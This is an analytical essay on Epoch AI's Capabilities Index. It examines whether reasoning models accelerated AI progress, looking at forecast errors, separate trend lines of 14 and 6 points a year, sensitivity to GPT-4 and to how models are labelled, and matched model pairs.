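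On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The split implies that progress is steady again at a higher rate, while a quadratic or an exponential implies that it's still speeding up. This uncertainty matters more for forecasts than for describing past progress, because curves that are close together over the next six months can be far apart after three years.

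### Predicting reasoning models before there were any

The split has an advantage over the other seven curves because Epoch has already assigned each hidden model to a group before the split predicts its score. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have known that reasoning models were coming or which releases would be reasoning models. Epoch also chose its eight candidate curves in 2026, when o1 was already well known.

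A more basic problem is that Epoch's first training period ends before any reasoning model existed, in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2024 for the time horizon. A line for reasoning models can't be fitted without data, and o1-mini alone wouldn't determine its slope. Epoch doesn't explain how it made predictions with the split in these windows. It might have used the non-reasoning line until there were enough reasoning models, or left those windows out.

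The ECI example shows how much this could matter. The table gives the six-month error, in ECI points, for a single straight line and for a separate line through the reasoning models. The last column gives the error for a straight line through the latest four frontier models, an arbitrary number, regardless of their labels. These errors are a reconstruction from the later edition of the index, not Epoch's own results.

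| Last model in the training data | Single line | Reasoning line | Latest four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 9.3 | – | 5.7 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 9.4 | – | 0.9 |
| o1, December 2024 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| o3, April 2025 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
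| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

In the six windows where a reasoning line exists, its average error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the latest-four rule and 5.7 for the single line. If the split has to use the single line in the first two windows, its average error over all eight rises to 3.9, compared with 2.7 for the latest-four rule. Which of these two methods is more accurate therefore depends on the step that Epoch did not explain. The single line has the largest error in either case.

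Some of the supposedly hidden information also gets into the training data through the ECI. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so results on benchmarks from 2025 affect the estimated difficulty of older benchmarks, which in turn affects the scores of models from 2023. An analyst in June 2024 would therefore have had somewhat different scores.

Models released after the report offer a cleaner test, because Epoch could not have known their scores when it chose the curves. The September table includes two such frontier models, GPT-5.5 Pro from April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 from June. When the lines are fitted to data up to GPT-5.4 Pro in March, the single line is off by 4.9 points, the reasoning line by 1.9 and the latest-four line by 1.0. Both models scored above the reasoning line's predictions. Two models are too few to tell whether that's noise or a further speed-up, but their scores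 fit the finding that progress is faster than a line through the whole period implies.

This makes the case for an acceleration much stronger than the case for separating reasoning from non-reasoning models. On the ECI, a forecaster who used only recent models, regardless of type, would have done about as well as one who separated the two types.

### Why the best forecast does not identify the cause

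Epoch calls the acceleration "driven by reasoning models" in its summary but "seemingly driven" in the heading over its results. The more cautious wording is closer to what forecasting errors can establish. On the ECI, every model that set an overall record from 12 September 2024 onwards is a reasoning model, and no earlier one is. Splitting the record-setting models into reasoning and non-reasoning therefore gives the same two groups as splitting them at that date. Anything else that began to raise scores that autumn would produce the same pair of lines and the same forecasts.

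In METR's data, whether a model is labeled reasoning or non-reasoning is only slightly less tied to its release date. On METR's older tasks, the non-reasoning October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1-preview, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch's set of numbered releases can also include later non-reasoning models that set no record, but there are few of these, and Epoch concedes that the reasoning and non-reasoning groups are not cleanly separate.

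Comparing the split with the piecewise line doesn't isolate the effect of the labels either. The piecewise line's segments have to meet, and its break date is estimated from the training data, whereas the split allows a jump and takes its date from the labels. If scores jumped with o1, the split would forecast better for that reason alone, whatever caused the jump. A fairer comparison would be with two lines that allow a jump at a date estimated without the labels, but Epoch's eight curves don't include such a pair.

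*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum analysis of METR's data, had the same problem with its own pair of lines. Since April 2026, it has linked to Epoch's report as a similar exercise. Epoch's forecasting test is more systematic than judging a chart by eye, but it can't separate two changes that happened together.

### The exception: WeirdML

Epoch AI found no sign of acceleration on the WeirdML V2 index, where a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggests that this is because of the unusually restrictive set-up. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits.

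Epoch also warns that the three measures showing an acceleration focus on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. But WeirdML is also a programming test, and a computer grades it by comparing the model's predictions with hidden labels. If its steady trend is real, checkable answers alone are not enough to cause an acceleration. The tasks may also have to resemble the ones developers train on.

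*Agentic WeirdML* describes a later experiment that relaxes one of the restrictions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same 17 tasks again, each working through its developer's coding tool. They could explore the training data, test their code on a graphics processor, and use up to 20 million tokens per task, but they still had no internet access and were limited to five graded submissions. Comparing these scores with the ordinary ones measures how much tools help these two models. Testing whether tools would have produced an acceleration would require running models from 2024 and 2025 in the same way, since an equal benefit for all models would raise the trend without changing its shape.

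The steady trend may also reflect a lack of data. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports WeirdML results for the major older models that were still available, going back to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which came out 15 months before o1-preview. Epoch estimates that only about a year of usable data predates reasoning models. With so little early data, a test could easily miss a real change in slope.

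WeirdML's low discrimination makes this harder. With the September ECI scores, Epoch AI's formula gives expected WeirdML scores of 13% for GPT-4's June 2023 version and 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later. An error of 5 percentage points in either WeirdML score would change the measured gain for that year by about half.

The forecasting test was also less likely to detect a break on WeirdML. Epoch's first training period for this index runs to January 2025, so it already includes o1-preview and o1. The test therefore didn't measure how well the curves predicted the arrival of reasoning models. On the ECI it did, and the single line's errors were largest in those windows. A straight line fitted across a change of slope would still tend to underestimate later models, but the error could be small because the training data include only a year of slow progress.

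Lewis instead takes the WeirdML result as a hint that newer benchmarks cause the bend in the ECI. A longer WeirdML record would help test this only if it included earlier models, many of which are no longer available.

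## Two lines on one index: 14 points a year against 6

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated its trend chart, using the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models that had forecast best in April. It took the index as of 1 September and fitted a straight line to the frontier models in each group. The line for the thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14.2 points a year. The line for the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6.4 points a year.

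The reasoning slope is the more reliable of the two because it hardly changes when any one model is left out. The non-reasoning slope depends heavily on GPT-4 and is 10.8 points a year without it.

### How Epoch drew the lines and the bands

This time Epoch did not extend the index to models from before 2023. The oldest model in the table is therefore Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scored 109.7. Under a mechanical rule, the non-reasoning line would have started with LLaMA-65B, because there was no older model to compare it with. Epoch started with GPT-4 instead, judging it the first real frontier model in the data. That is sensible, since GPT-3.5 had already scored far more than LLaMA-65B in 2022.

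Around each line Epoch drew a band that should contain the next record-setting model in that group nine times out of ten. It has 500 bootstrap versions of the index, each with slightly different scores for every model. In each version $d$, Epoch found the frontier again and fitted a line with intercept $a_d$, slope $b_d$ and residual standard deviation $s_d$, which measures how far models typically fall from the line. It then averaged the 500 resulting forecasts:

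$$F(y \mid t) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{d=1}^{500} F_{\nu_d}\left(\frac{y - a_d - b_d t}{s_d}\right)$$

Here $F(y \mid t)$ is the probability that a record-setting model released at date $t$ scores at most $y$. $F_{\nu_d}$ is the Student-$t$ distribution, which resembles a bell curve but allows more extreme values when a line is fitted to few points. The band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

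The bands therefore cover errors in the scores and the scatter of models around the line. They are somewhat too narrow for forecasts, because the formula leaves out the standard allowance for dates far from the middle of the data. For the reasoning line in September 2026, that allowance would make the scatter term about 17% larger. The bands are also reliable only if progress within each group follows a straight line.

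### The jump and the slope

On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Given Epoch's published difficulty and discrimination values for each benchmark, it raises the expected score from 26% to 34% on WeirdML and from 6% to 15% on ARC-AGI.

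o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous record holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gap is larger than the jump estimated from the fitted lines, but the record was twelve weeks old and non-reasoning models had probably improved in the meantime, which the lines account for. Based on the scatter of the models around the lines, the jump has a 90% interval of roughly 3 to 6.4 points.

Over a longer period, the difference in slope matters more than the jump. If the non-reasoning line had continued to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it would have reached 143.7, 18.2 points below the reasoning line. The jump accounts for 4.7 of those points and the difference in slope for the other 13.5. About three-quarters of the apparent benefit of reasoning models therefore depends on the difference between 14 and 6 points a year.

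### How much the baseline depends on GPT-4

The ten non-reasoning models do not follow their line closely:

| Model | Release date | ECI | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | +3.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | −1.1 |
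| Gemini 1.5 Pro, September version | 24 Sep 2024 | 132.69 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | 22 Oct 2024 | 134.29 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December version | 11 Dec 2024 | 135.16 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February version | 5 Feb 2025 | 135.80 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 137.63 | +2.1 |

The first model is above the line, the next five are below it and the last four are above it again. Fitting a straight line to a curve that bends upwards produces this pattern. If the models scattered randomly around a steady trend, the plus and minus signs would be mixed.

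GPT-4 is alone at the start because no other model in the index beat it for 352 days, a stretch that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record run. That isolation gives it great influence over the slope. Statisticians measure such influence by a point's leverage:

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t_i - \bar t)^2}{\sum_j (t_j - \bar t)^2}$$

If model $i$'s score were one point higher, the fitted line would be $h_i$ points higher at that model's date. The leverages in a straight-line fit add up to 2, so the average for ten models is 0.2. GPT-4's leverage is 0.68. It was released 483 days before the group's average date, and the square of that distance makes up 58% of the sum in the denominator. The earliest reasoning model, o1-mini, has a leverage of 0.36.

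GPT-4's high leverage is a problem because GPT-4 lies off the trend that the other nine models follow. Those nine all lie within 0.9 points of a line that rises by 10.8 points a year. Extended back to March 2023, that line gives a score of 116, ten points below GPT-4's. GPT-4 was either unusually advanced for its time or the last model before progress slowed for a year.

Removing any other non-reasoning model changes the slope by at most 0.6 points a year. Removing o1-mini lowers the reasoning slope from 14.2 to 13.9, and removing any one of the thirteen reasoning models leaves it between 13.8 and 14.6.

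GPT-4's score is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. With the other scores unchanged, the low end would give a non-reasoning slope of 8.8 points a year and the high end a slope of 4.7. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores 121.9 in the table, 4.3 points less than the March version. Perhaps the update was worse at these tests, but with so few early results the difference could easily be noise.

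Dropping GPT-4 tests how much it matters but doesn't give a better estimate, because a line that starts with Claude 3 Opus covers only a year. The fairest approach is to try several reasonable starting points, as the table below does. Scores for models from before 2023 come from Epoch's December 2025 analysis. The row for GPT-4's June version leaves out the March version and puts an earlier GPT-4 Turbo on the frontier. The last column shows how far each non-reasoning line, extended to 9 June 2026, is below the reasoning line.

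| First model on the non-reasoning line | Slope (points a year) | Reasoning slope divided by this | Jump in September 2024 | Gap in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 19 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 18 |
| GPT-4's June 2023 version | 9.5 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 10.8 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 11 |

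Reasoning models improve faster in every row, but the ratio ranges from 1.3 to 2.4, and Epoch's choice is near the top of that range. An ordinary regression interval would not show this uncertainty, because it is calculated with the starting point and the straight line fixed. For the line through GPT-4, the interval is 4.2 to 8.6 points a year, which excludes two of the other slopes in the table.

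The jump varies much less, from 4.5 to 4.9 points, because the middle of the non-reasoning data lies close to September 2024, and tilting the line changes its height there very little. The months of progress it represents do depend on the slope. Against the steepest baseline, the jump equals five and a half months of progress instead of nine.

### Less than six months of overlap

The two lines also cover different periods, which would be a problem even if the baseline were secure. They overlap for only 168 days, from 12 September 2024 to 27 February 2025. Eleven of the thirteen reasoning models came out after the non-reasoning line ends, and those eleven alone give a slope of 14.6 points a year. The figure of 14 is therefore a rate for 2025 and 2026, a period for which Epoch has no non-reasoning line.

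A difference between the two types should show most clearly during the overlap, because both are compared over the same period. Over those 168 days, the gap between the best scores narrowed from 6.6 points on 12 September, when o1-mini led Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 5.0 points on 27 February, when o1 led GPT-4.5. If the two groups were improving at 14.2 and 6.4 points a year, the gap should have widened by 3.6 points.

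This is weak evidence that the slopes were equal. The overlap contains only two record-setting reasoning models, and the gap depends on when each company happened to release a model. In mid-December, after o1 came out, the gap was 7.5 points. The errors in individual scores are also large compared with the expected widening. Still, the difference in slope comes almost entirely from outside the only period in which both groups have data, so it may reflect faster progress in general after February 2025.

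### What would have happened without reasoning models

Using the chart to measure what reasoning models contributed requires an estimate of how scores would have risen without them. The non-reasoning line stops in February 2025 because developers moved their effort to reasoning models and Epoch counts every later release as a reasoning model. Its slope measures how fast non-reasoning models improved while developers were still trying to make them the best models available. Extending the line cannot show what the same companies would have achieved with the money, chips and researchers they had in 2026 if reasoning training had not worked.

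Without reasoning models, non-reasoning models might have improved by considerably more than 6.4 points a year, because developers would have put at least some of the resources spent on reasoning into larger models, better data or a different training method. Some observers believe that the models released in 2023 and 2024 used little more training compute than GPT-4 because the next generation of data centres was not ready. If so, the non-reasoning line covers a period when scaling slowed, and the larger models that followed would have raised it anyway.

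They might also have done worse. In late 2024, many people thought that making models larger had begun to bring smaller gains, and that reasoning training had arrived just in time to prevent a slowdown. Supporters of this view often cite GPT-4.5, which many found disappointing for its size. GPT-4.5 scored 2.1 points above the non-reasoning line, so the index shows little sign of a slowdown by then, though one model is weak evidence about the following year and a half.

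The last few models on the old line may not be a clean baseline either. Once o1 existed, companies had a reason to move their best people and chips away from non-reasoning models, which would have slowed progress on those models. Companies could also train non-reasoning models on answers written by reasoning models, which would have sped up progress. It is impossible to separate these effects from the scores alone. The gap of 11 to 19 points in June 2026 is therefore the distance between a trend and several extensions of an older trend. It estimates what reasoning models added only under the assumption that nothing else would have changed.

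### Why a jump in September can look like a bend in April

The earlier search in Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis put the change of pace at April 2024, before the first reasoning model. This may be because the search used a line that could bend but not jump. The two-line fit has a jump between its lines, so they meet at a date other than that of the jump.

Let $J$ be the jump, $m_1$ the old slope and $m_2$ the new one. At $s$ years after 12 September 2024, the distance between the lines is $J + (m_2 - m_1)s$. They cross where this is zero:

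$$s = -\frac{J}{m_2 - m_1} = -\frac{4.7}{14.2 - 6.4} \approx -0.60$$

The minus sign means that the two lines cross about seven months before September, in early February 2024. A line that follows both trends without a jump would have to bend there. A bigger jump or a smaller change of slope would make the crossing earlier.

A continuous fit won't bend exactly at the crossing, because it must also pass near the models released between February and September. An artificial example uses the release dates of the 18 models in the September table that set an overall record from GPT-4 onwards. It places the five released before o1-mini exactly on the non-reasoning line and the other thirteen exactly on the reasoning line. These scores have no noise and no acceleration before September 2024, but the best continuous fit bends on about 11 April 2024, with slopes of 6.4 points a year before that date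 and 15.1 after.

Epoch's date was 8 April. The close match is partly luck, because Epoch's search used an older edition of the index and went back to 2021. But the example shows that a jump in September is enough to produce a bend in April, which removes the main reason for thinking that an April bend rules out reasoning models as the cause.

Non-reasoning scores also began rising faster in spring 2024. The record for non-reasoning models rose by 0.3 points in the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 3.5 points in the next sixteen weeks, a rate of about 11 points a year. All of these models came out before o1-mini, so neither a jump in September 2024 nor a continuous fit can explain their scores. Non-reasoning models continued at a similar pace, about 9.5 points a year, between September 2024 and February 2025.

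That could be a speed-up or just the end of the pause after GPT-4, depending on which model the earlier trend starts from. The frontier rose by 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, but by 10 points a year starting instead from Gopher, which was released just three months before GPT-3.5.

The scores fit two changes better than one. Non-reasoning models began to improve by about 11 points a year early in 2024. The first reasoning models then added a jump of nearly 5 points, and the frontier has risen 14 points a year since. If so, the change of slope that coincides with reasoning models is about 3 points a year rather than 8. The smaller figure is also uncertain, because it rests on one year of non-reasoning scores, and Epoch's interval for Claude 3 Opus alone is almost seven points wide.

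### Later models against the forecast

Epoch took its data two days before OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The reasoning line predicts a score of 165.3 for a record-setting model on that rollout date, with a band from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 166, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Epoch has also listed it at 167. Both scores are within two points of the prediction.

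That difference is about as large as the revisions Epoch makes when it refits the index. In June, ProPakistani reported Epoch's scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as 161 and 160, while the September table lists them as 162.5 and 161.7. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 161.1 in the September table to 162 in Lee's comparison. If Astra's score includes the same increase, it would be about 165 on the September scale, almost exactly on the line.

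The prediction was good, but it was also easy because Claude Fable 5, the last model on the line, came out only 86 days before Astra. Starting from Fable 5's score of 162.5, steady progress at 14.2 points a year gives 165.8 for 3 September, while 10.8 points a year gives 165.0 and 6.4 gives 164.0. A single straight line through all 18 overall record holders since GPT-4, without separating reasoning from non-reasoning models, gives 164.3, although it fits past scores badly and puts GPT-4 nine points too low. All four figures lie inside Epoch's band.

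Astra's score is strong evidence only against extending the old non-reasoning line, which would have reached 145 by then, a level reasoning models had already passed by early 2025. Three months is far too short to distinguish a rate of 14 points a year from a rate of 11. Even after a full year, the two projections differ by 3.4 points, less than half the width of the band.

The line describes only models that set records, so the models that didn't are also informative. No model beat Claude Fable 5 between its release in June and the end of August. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored 161.1 and 161.6, while the line rose from 162.0 to 165. By 23 October the line had reached 167.2. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon at 166 that day, tied with Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra shared first place. Several companies had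 come close to the line, but none had moved clearly above it.

An overall score near the line can also hide large differences between subjects. Lee reports separate versions of the index for maths and software engineering. Astra scored 170 on maths, a record, and 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. That six-point gap between Astra's scores is several times the error of the overall forecast, so a different mix of benchmarks could easily have put Astra further from the line.

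Newer models can further test the line. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The line gives an ECI score of 168.2 for a record-setting model on that date, with a band from 164.6 to 174.3. Scores on other indexes can't replace an ECI score. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65, but that index has its own benchmarks and scale.

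Later ECI scores may need converting as well. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of fitting the index, intended to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. A fair check of the September forecast would require refitting the thirteen original models with the new method before comparing their line with newer scores. Otherwise, the effect of the new method could be mistaken for a change in the pace of progress.

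## Models that are hard to label

Both of Epoch AI's trend lines depend on which models count as reasoning models. For its September 2026 chart, Epoch classified models mostly by release date. It counted every model up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It counted every later model as a reasoning model.

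This rule puts some ordinary language models, such as GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, both from April 2025, in the reasoning group. These mistakes don't affect the reasoning line, because none of the misplaced models scored high enough to set a record among reasoning models. But they end the non-reasoning line too early. Several later models without a thinking mode scored higher than GPT-4.5, and adding the ones that set records raises the slope from 6.4 points a year to between 7 and 8.

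### Models that fit neither group

Epoch AI noted in April that longer answers, heavier reinforcement learning and visible reasoning arrived at about the same time. However, a model can have one of these features without the others.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single model whose extended thinking users can switch on or off. Epoch AI lists it with thinking off and with thinking budgets from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, but gives the same ECI for every setting. In its December 2025 table, Epoch AI marked the score "64k thinking", so the reasoning label seems right for that number. If the model were labeled non-reasoning with the same score, it would replace GPT-4.5 at the end of the non-reasoning line and raise that line's slope to 7.3. The reasoning line would stay the same, since o1 had already scored higher.

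GPT-5 also combines modes. In ChatGPT, it sends each question to either a fast model or one that reasons for longer, so a test run through ChatGPT could mix both kinds of answer in one score. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at fixed settings, from minimal to high reasoning effort, but again gives one ECI for all of them.

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has no thinking mode but learned partly from a model that has one. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to check and reflect on its work. The report still compares V3 with models that don't write long chains of thought. According to Epoch AI, the teacher was a version of R1 that DeepSeek had not yet released, built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5.

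Some of this influence can come from ordinary web text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the maths and code in the data exposed the model to a lot of written reasoning.

DeepSeek also made several small reasoning models without training them with reinforcement learning. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, using about 800,000 samples for the Qwen versions. DeepSeek reported that these models did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. A definition of reasoning models that requires reinforcement learning would exclude the fine-tuned models, even though they learned to imitate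 a reasoning model's full step-by-step reasoning.

Kimi K2 is hard to label because Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained it with reinforcement learning but released it in July 2025 without a thinking mode. Artificial Analysis (2025) classifies the July and September Instruct versions as non-reasoning and Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, as the family's first reasoning model.

Qwen3-235B is the clearest example of a date rule failing to separate reasoning models from non-reasoning ones. Alibaba released separate Instruct and Thinking versions in July 2025. Epoch AI lists the same size and training compute for both, but the Thinking version scores almost six points higher. Epoch's September rule puts both in the reasoning group.

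### Four ways to draw the boundary

An analyst could sort models by how developers trained them, the mode used in the test, the length of their answers, or their release date. The table compares the first three rules with Epoch's, which sorts by release date with exceptions.

| Model and setting | Training | Mode in the test | Answer length | Epoch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | Reasoning | Non-reasoning | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
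| DeepSeek-V3 | Unclear | Non-reasoning | Non-reasoning | Non-reasoning |
| Small models trained on R1's answers | Unclear | Reasoning | Reasoning | Non-reasoning |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | Unclear | Non-reasoning | Depends on cut-off | Reasoning |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | Unclear | Non-reasoning | Depends on cut-off | Reasoning |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning |
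| GPT-5, high effort | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning |

Some of these disagreements don't affect the trend lines. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, two points below the non-reasoning record at the time, and its March 2025 update scored half a point below GPT-4.5. The small models trained on R1's answers have no ECI score.

Training is the most relevant criterion for measuring what reasoning training contributed, but it is also the hardest to apply because developers rarely publish enough detail. If learning from a reasoning model's output is enough to make a model a reasoning model, even GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash might count as reasoning models. Keeping only models released before o1-preview leaves five on Epoch's non-reasoning line, with a slope of 2.3 points a year, or 11.5 without GPT-4. Even this cut-off may not be strict enough, since a company can train a model on a reasoning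 model's output before releasing the reasoning model, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3.

Classifying models by how they were trained could also change the reasoning trend line. If the suspicions about the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training were right, it would count as a reasoning model, and including it would raise the reasoning slope from 14.2 to 15.1 points a year.

Sorting models by the mode used in the test is easier and describes what the score measures. It moves Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B Instruct to the non-reasoning group and allows Claude 3.7 Sonnet to appear in both. That requires a separate score for each mode, which Epoch's index doesn't provide. GPT-5's minimal setting would still be borderline, because it reduces reasoning without necessarily switching it off.

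Models can be classified by answer length without knowing how they were trained. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Switching thinking on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, to roughly 20 to 60 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Any cut-off between 3 and 20 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output would separate the two modes, but other models may not leave such a wide gap. A model with a thinking budget of 1,000 tokens could write less than an ordinary model that explains its answer at length. Models also need less working for easy questions than for hard ones, so a model could change groups from one benchmark to the next.

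Release dates are easy to look up, but they can also be ambiguous. Epoch AI lists 17 February 2025 as the publication date of xAI's Grok 3 but dates the version it tested to 9 April. Epoch's chart uses the April date, which makes Grok 3 a reasoning model. Under the same rule, the February date would make it a non-reasoning model. Grok 3 would then replace GPT-4.5 as the last model on the line, and the slope would be 6.7.

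The larger problem with a date rule is that it leaves no non-reasoning models after February 2025 for comparison.

### Extending the non-reasoning line

Sorting by mode lets the non-reasoning line continue past GPT-4.5 if the added models were tested with thinking off. Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max appear to qualify, because Epoch AI lists both as Instruct versions. Grok 3 probably does too, because Epoch lists no thinking setting for it but lists low and high settings for Grok-3 mini. This isn't conclusive, since Grok 4, a reasoning model, also has an entry without a setting.

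GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, is harder to label. Its name suggests that it answers without long thinking, but Epoch's September table doesn't give the test settings. The main estimate therefore excludes it, and the table below includes it only as an alternative.

Each of the first four rows adds one model to the row above. The slopes, in points a year, come from refitting the line to Epoch's September scores.

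| Last model on the line | Starting from GPT-4 | Starting from Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 (Epoch's choice) | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Grok 3, April 2025 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | 7.9 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026, instead of Qwen3-Max | 7.0 | 8.5 |

With all three accepted models included, the slope is 7.9 points a year. Leaving out Grok 3 lowers it to 7.8. Qwen3-Max has the least certain score of the three, at 143.8 with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. If its score were at the low end of that interval, Qwen3-Max would fall just below Kimi K2 and off the frontier, and the slope would be 7.3. At the high end, the slope would be 10.4.

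The choice of starting point still matters more than the added models. But those models can help decide between the two starting points, because neither line that ends with GPT-4.5 uses their scores. When extended, the line from GPT-4 underestimates Grok 3 by 2.8 points, Kimi K2 by 2.7 and Qwen3-Max by 4.6. The line from Claude 3 Opus is within 0.8 points of all three.

This supports the view that progress paused after GPT-4 and that non-reasoning models improved by about 11 points a year from early 2024. It also suggests this pace lasted until at least summer 2025, well after companies had turned to reasoning models. Three models are not much evidence, and the last one's score is very uncertain, but a rate of 6.4 points a year fits them poorly.

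If GPT-5.5 Instant took the tests with thinking off, its score of 143.6 is 6.5 points below the steeper line's value for May 2026 and almost exactly on Epoch's slower line. It also scored slightly lower than Qwen3-Max did eight months earlier. A model designed for quick answers is a poor guide to the best score possible without thinking, so these results are only weak evidence that non-reasoning progress has stalled.

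The strongest recent models with thinking switched off would be a better guide to non-reasoning progress. Epoch AI lists such versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but gives them the same ECI as the versions with thinking on. Epoch AI only scores models with results on at least four benchmarks, so each mode would need at least four results of its own. Without separate scores, the index can't show how non-reasoning models improved after September 2025.

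### Which findings survive relabelling

The reasoning slope of 14.2 points a year hardly depends on the labels. All thirteen models on that line were trained as reasoning models and tested in reasoning mode. Fitting every record-holder since 12 September 2024, regardless of label, would give the same line.

The jump in September 2024 also remains when the non-reasoning line is extended to Qwen3-Max. It is 4.0 points if the line starts from GPT-4 and 4.9 if it starts from Claude 3 Opus, compared with 4.7 on Epoch's chart.

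The difference in slope is less certain. The extra models lengthen the overlap between the two groups from 168 days to 377, so the groups can be compared over roughly the same year. From 12 September 2024 to 24 September 2025, the record-setting reasoning models rose by 14.0 points a year and the non-reasoning ones by 10.5, or 9.8 without Qwen3-Max. The difference is about 4 points a year, half of what Epoch's chart shows.

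Even that difference depends heavily on o1-mini, the first of only six reasoning models in this comparison. Without it, the reasoning slope for the year falls to 11.4, less than a point above the non-reasoning slope. Reasoning models were clearly ahead throughout the year, but the evidence that they were improving faster is much weaker.

The extended line shows how quickly models improved at answering without long thinking, but reasoning research may have caused part of that improvement. A smaller difference in slope therefore does not mean that reasoning training contributed less. Kimi K2 was trained with reinforcement learning but had no thinking mode, and other recent models may have learned from reasoning models' answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did. When models are sorted by mode, all of these gains count as non-reasoning progress, though some could be attributed to reasoning methods if models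 were sorted by training instead.

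## Matched pairs: GPT-4o and o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet

A matched pair is a reasoning model and the ordinary model its developer probably built it from. The two often come out within weeks of each other, so comparing them removes much of the effect of time, which complicates the trend lines. OpenAI released o1 just 27 days after the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Even at 11 points a year, near the top of the range for non-reasoning models, 27 days of ordinary progress adds less than one point to the ECI. Epoch AI also thinks training such a reasoning model most likely took less than 20% more compute than training its predecessor, so the extra compute can't explain much of the difference in scores.

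In 2025, Epoch used pairs like these to estimate that early reasoning models did as well as ordinary models trained with roughly ten times as much compute. The typical pair differs by 6 or 7 points on the ECI, somewhat more than the 4.7-point gap between the trend lines. The gain varies greatly between benchmarks and is largest in competition maths.

### Turning a higher score into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define the compute-equivalent gain of a new method in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$ without the method and $p^*$ with it. If reaching $p^*$ without it would take training compute $C'$, the gain is $C'/C$.

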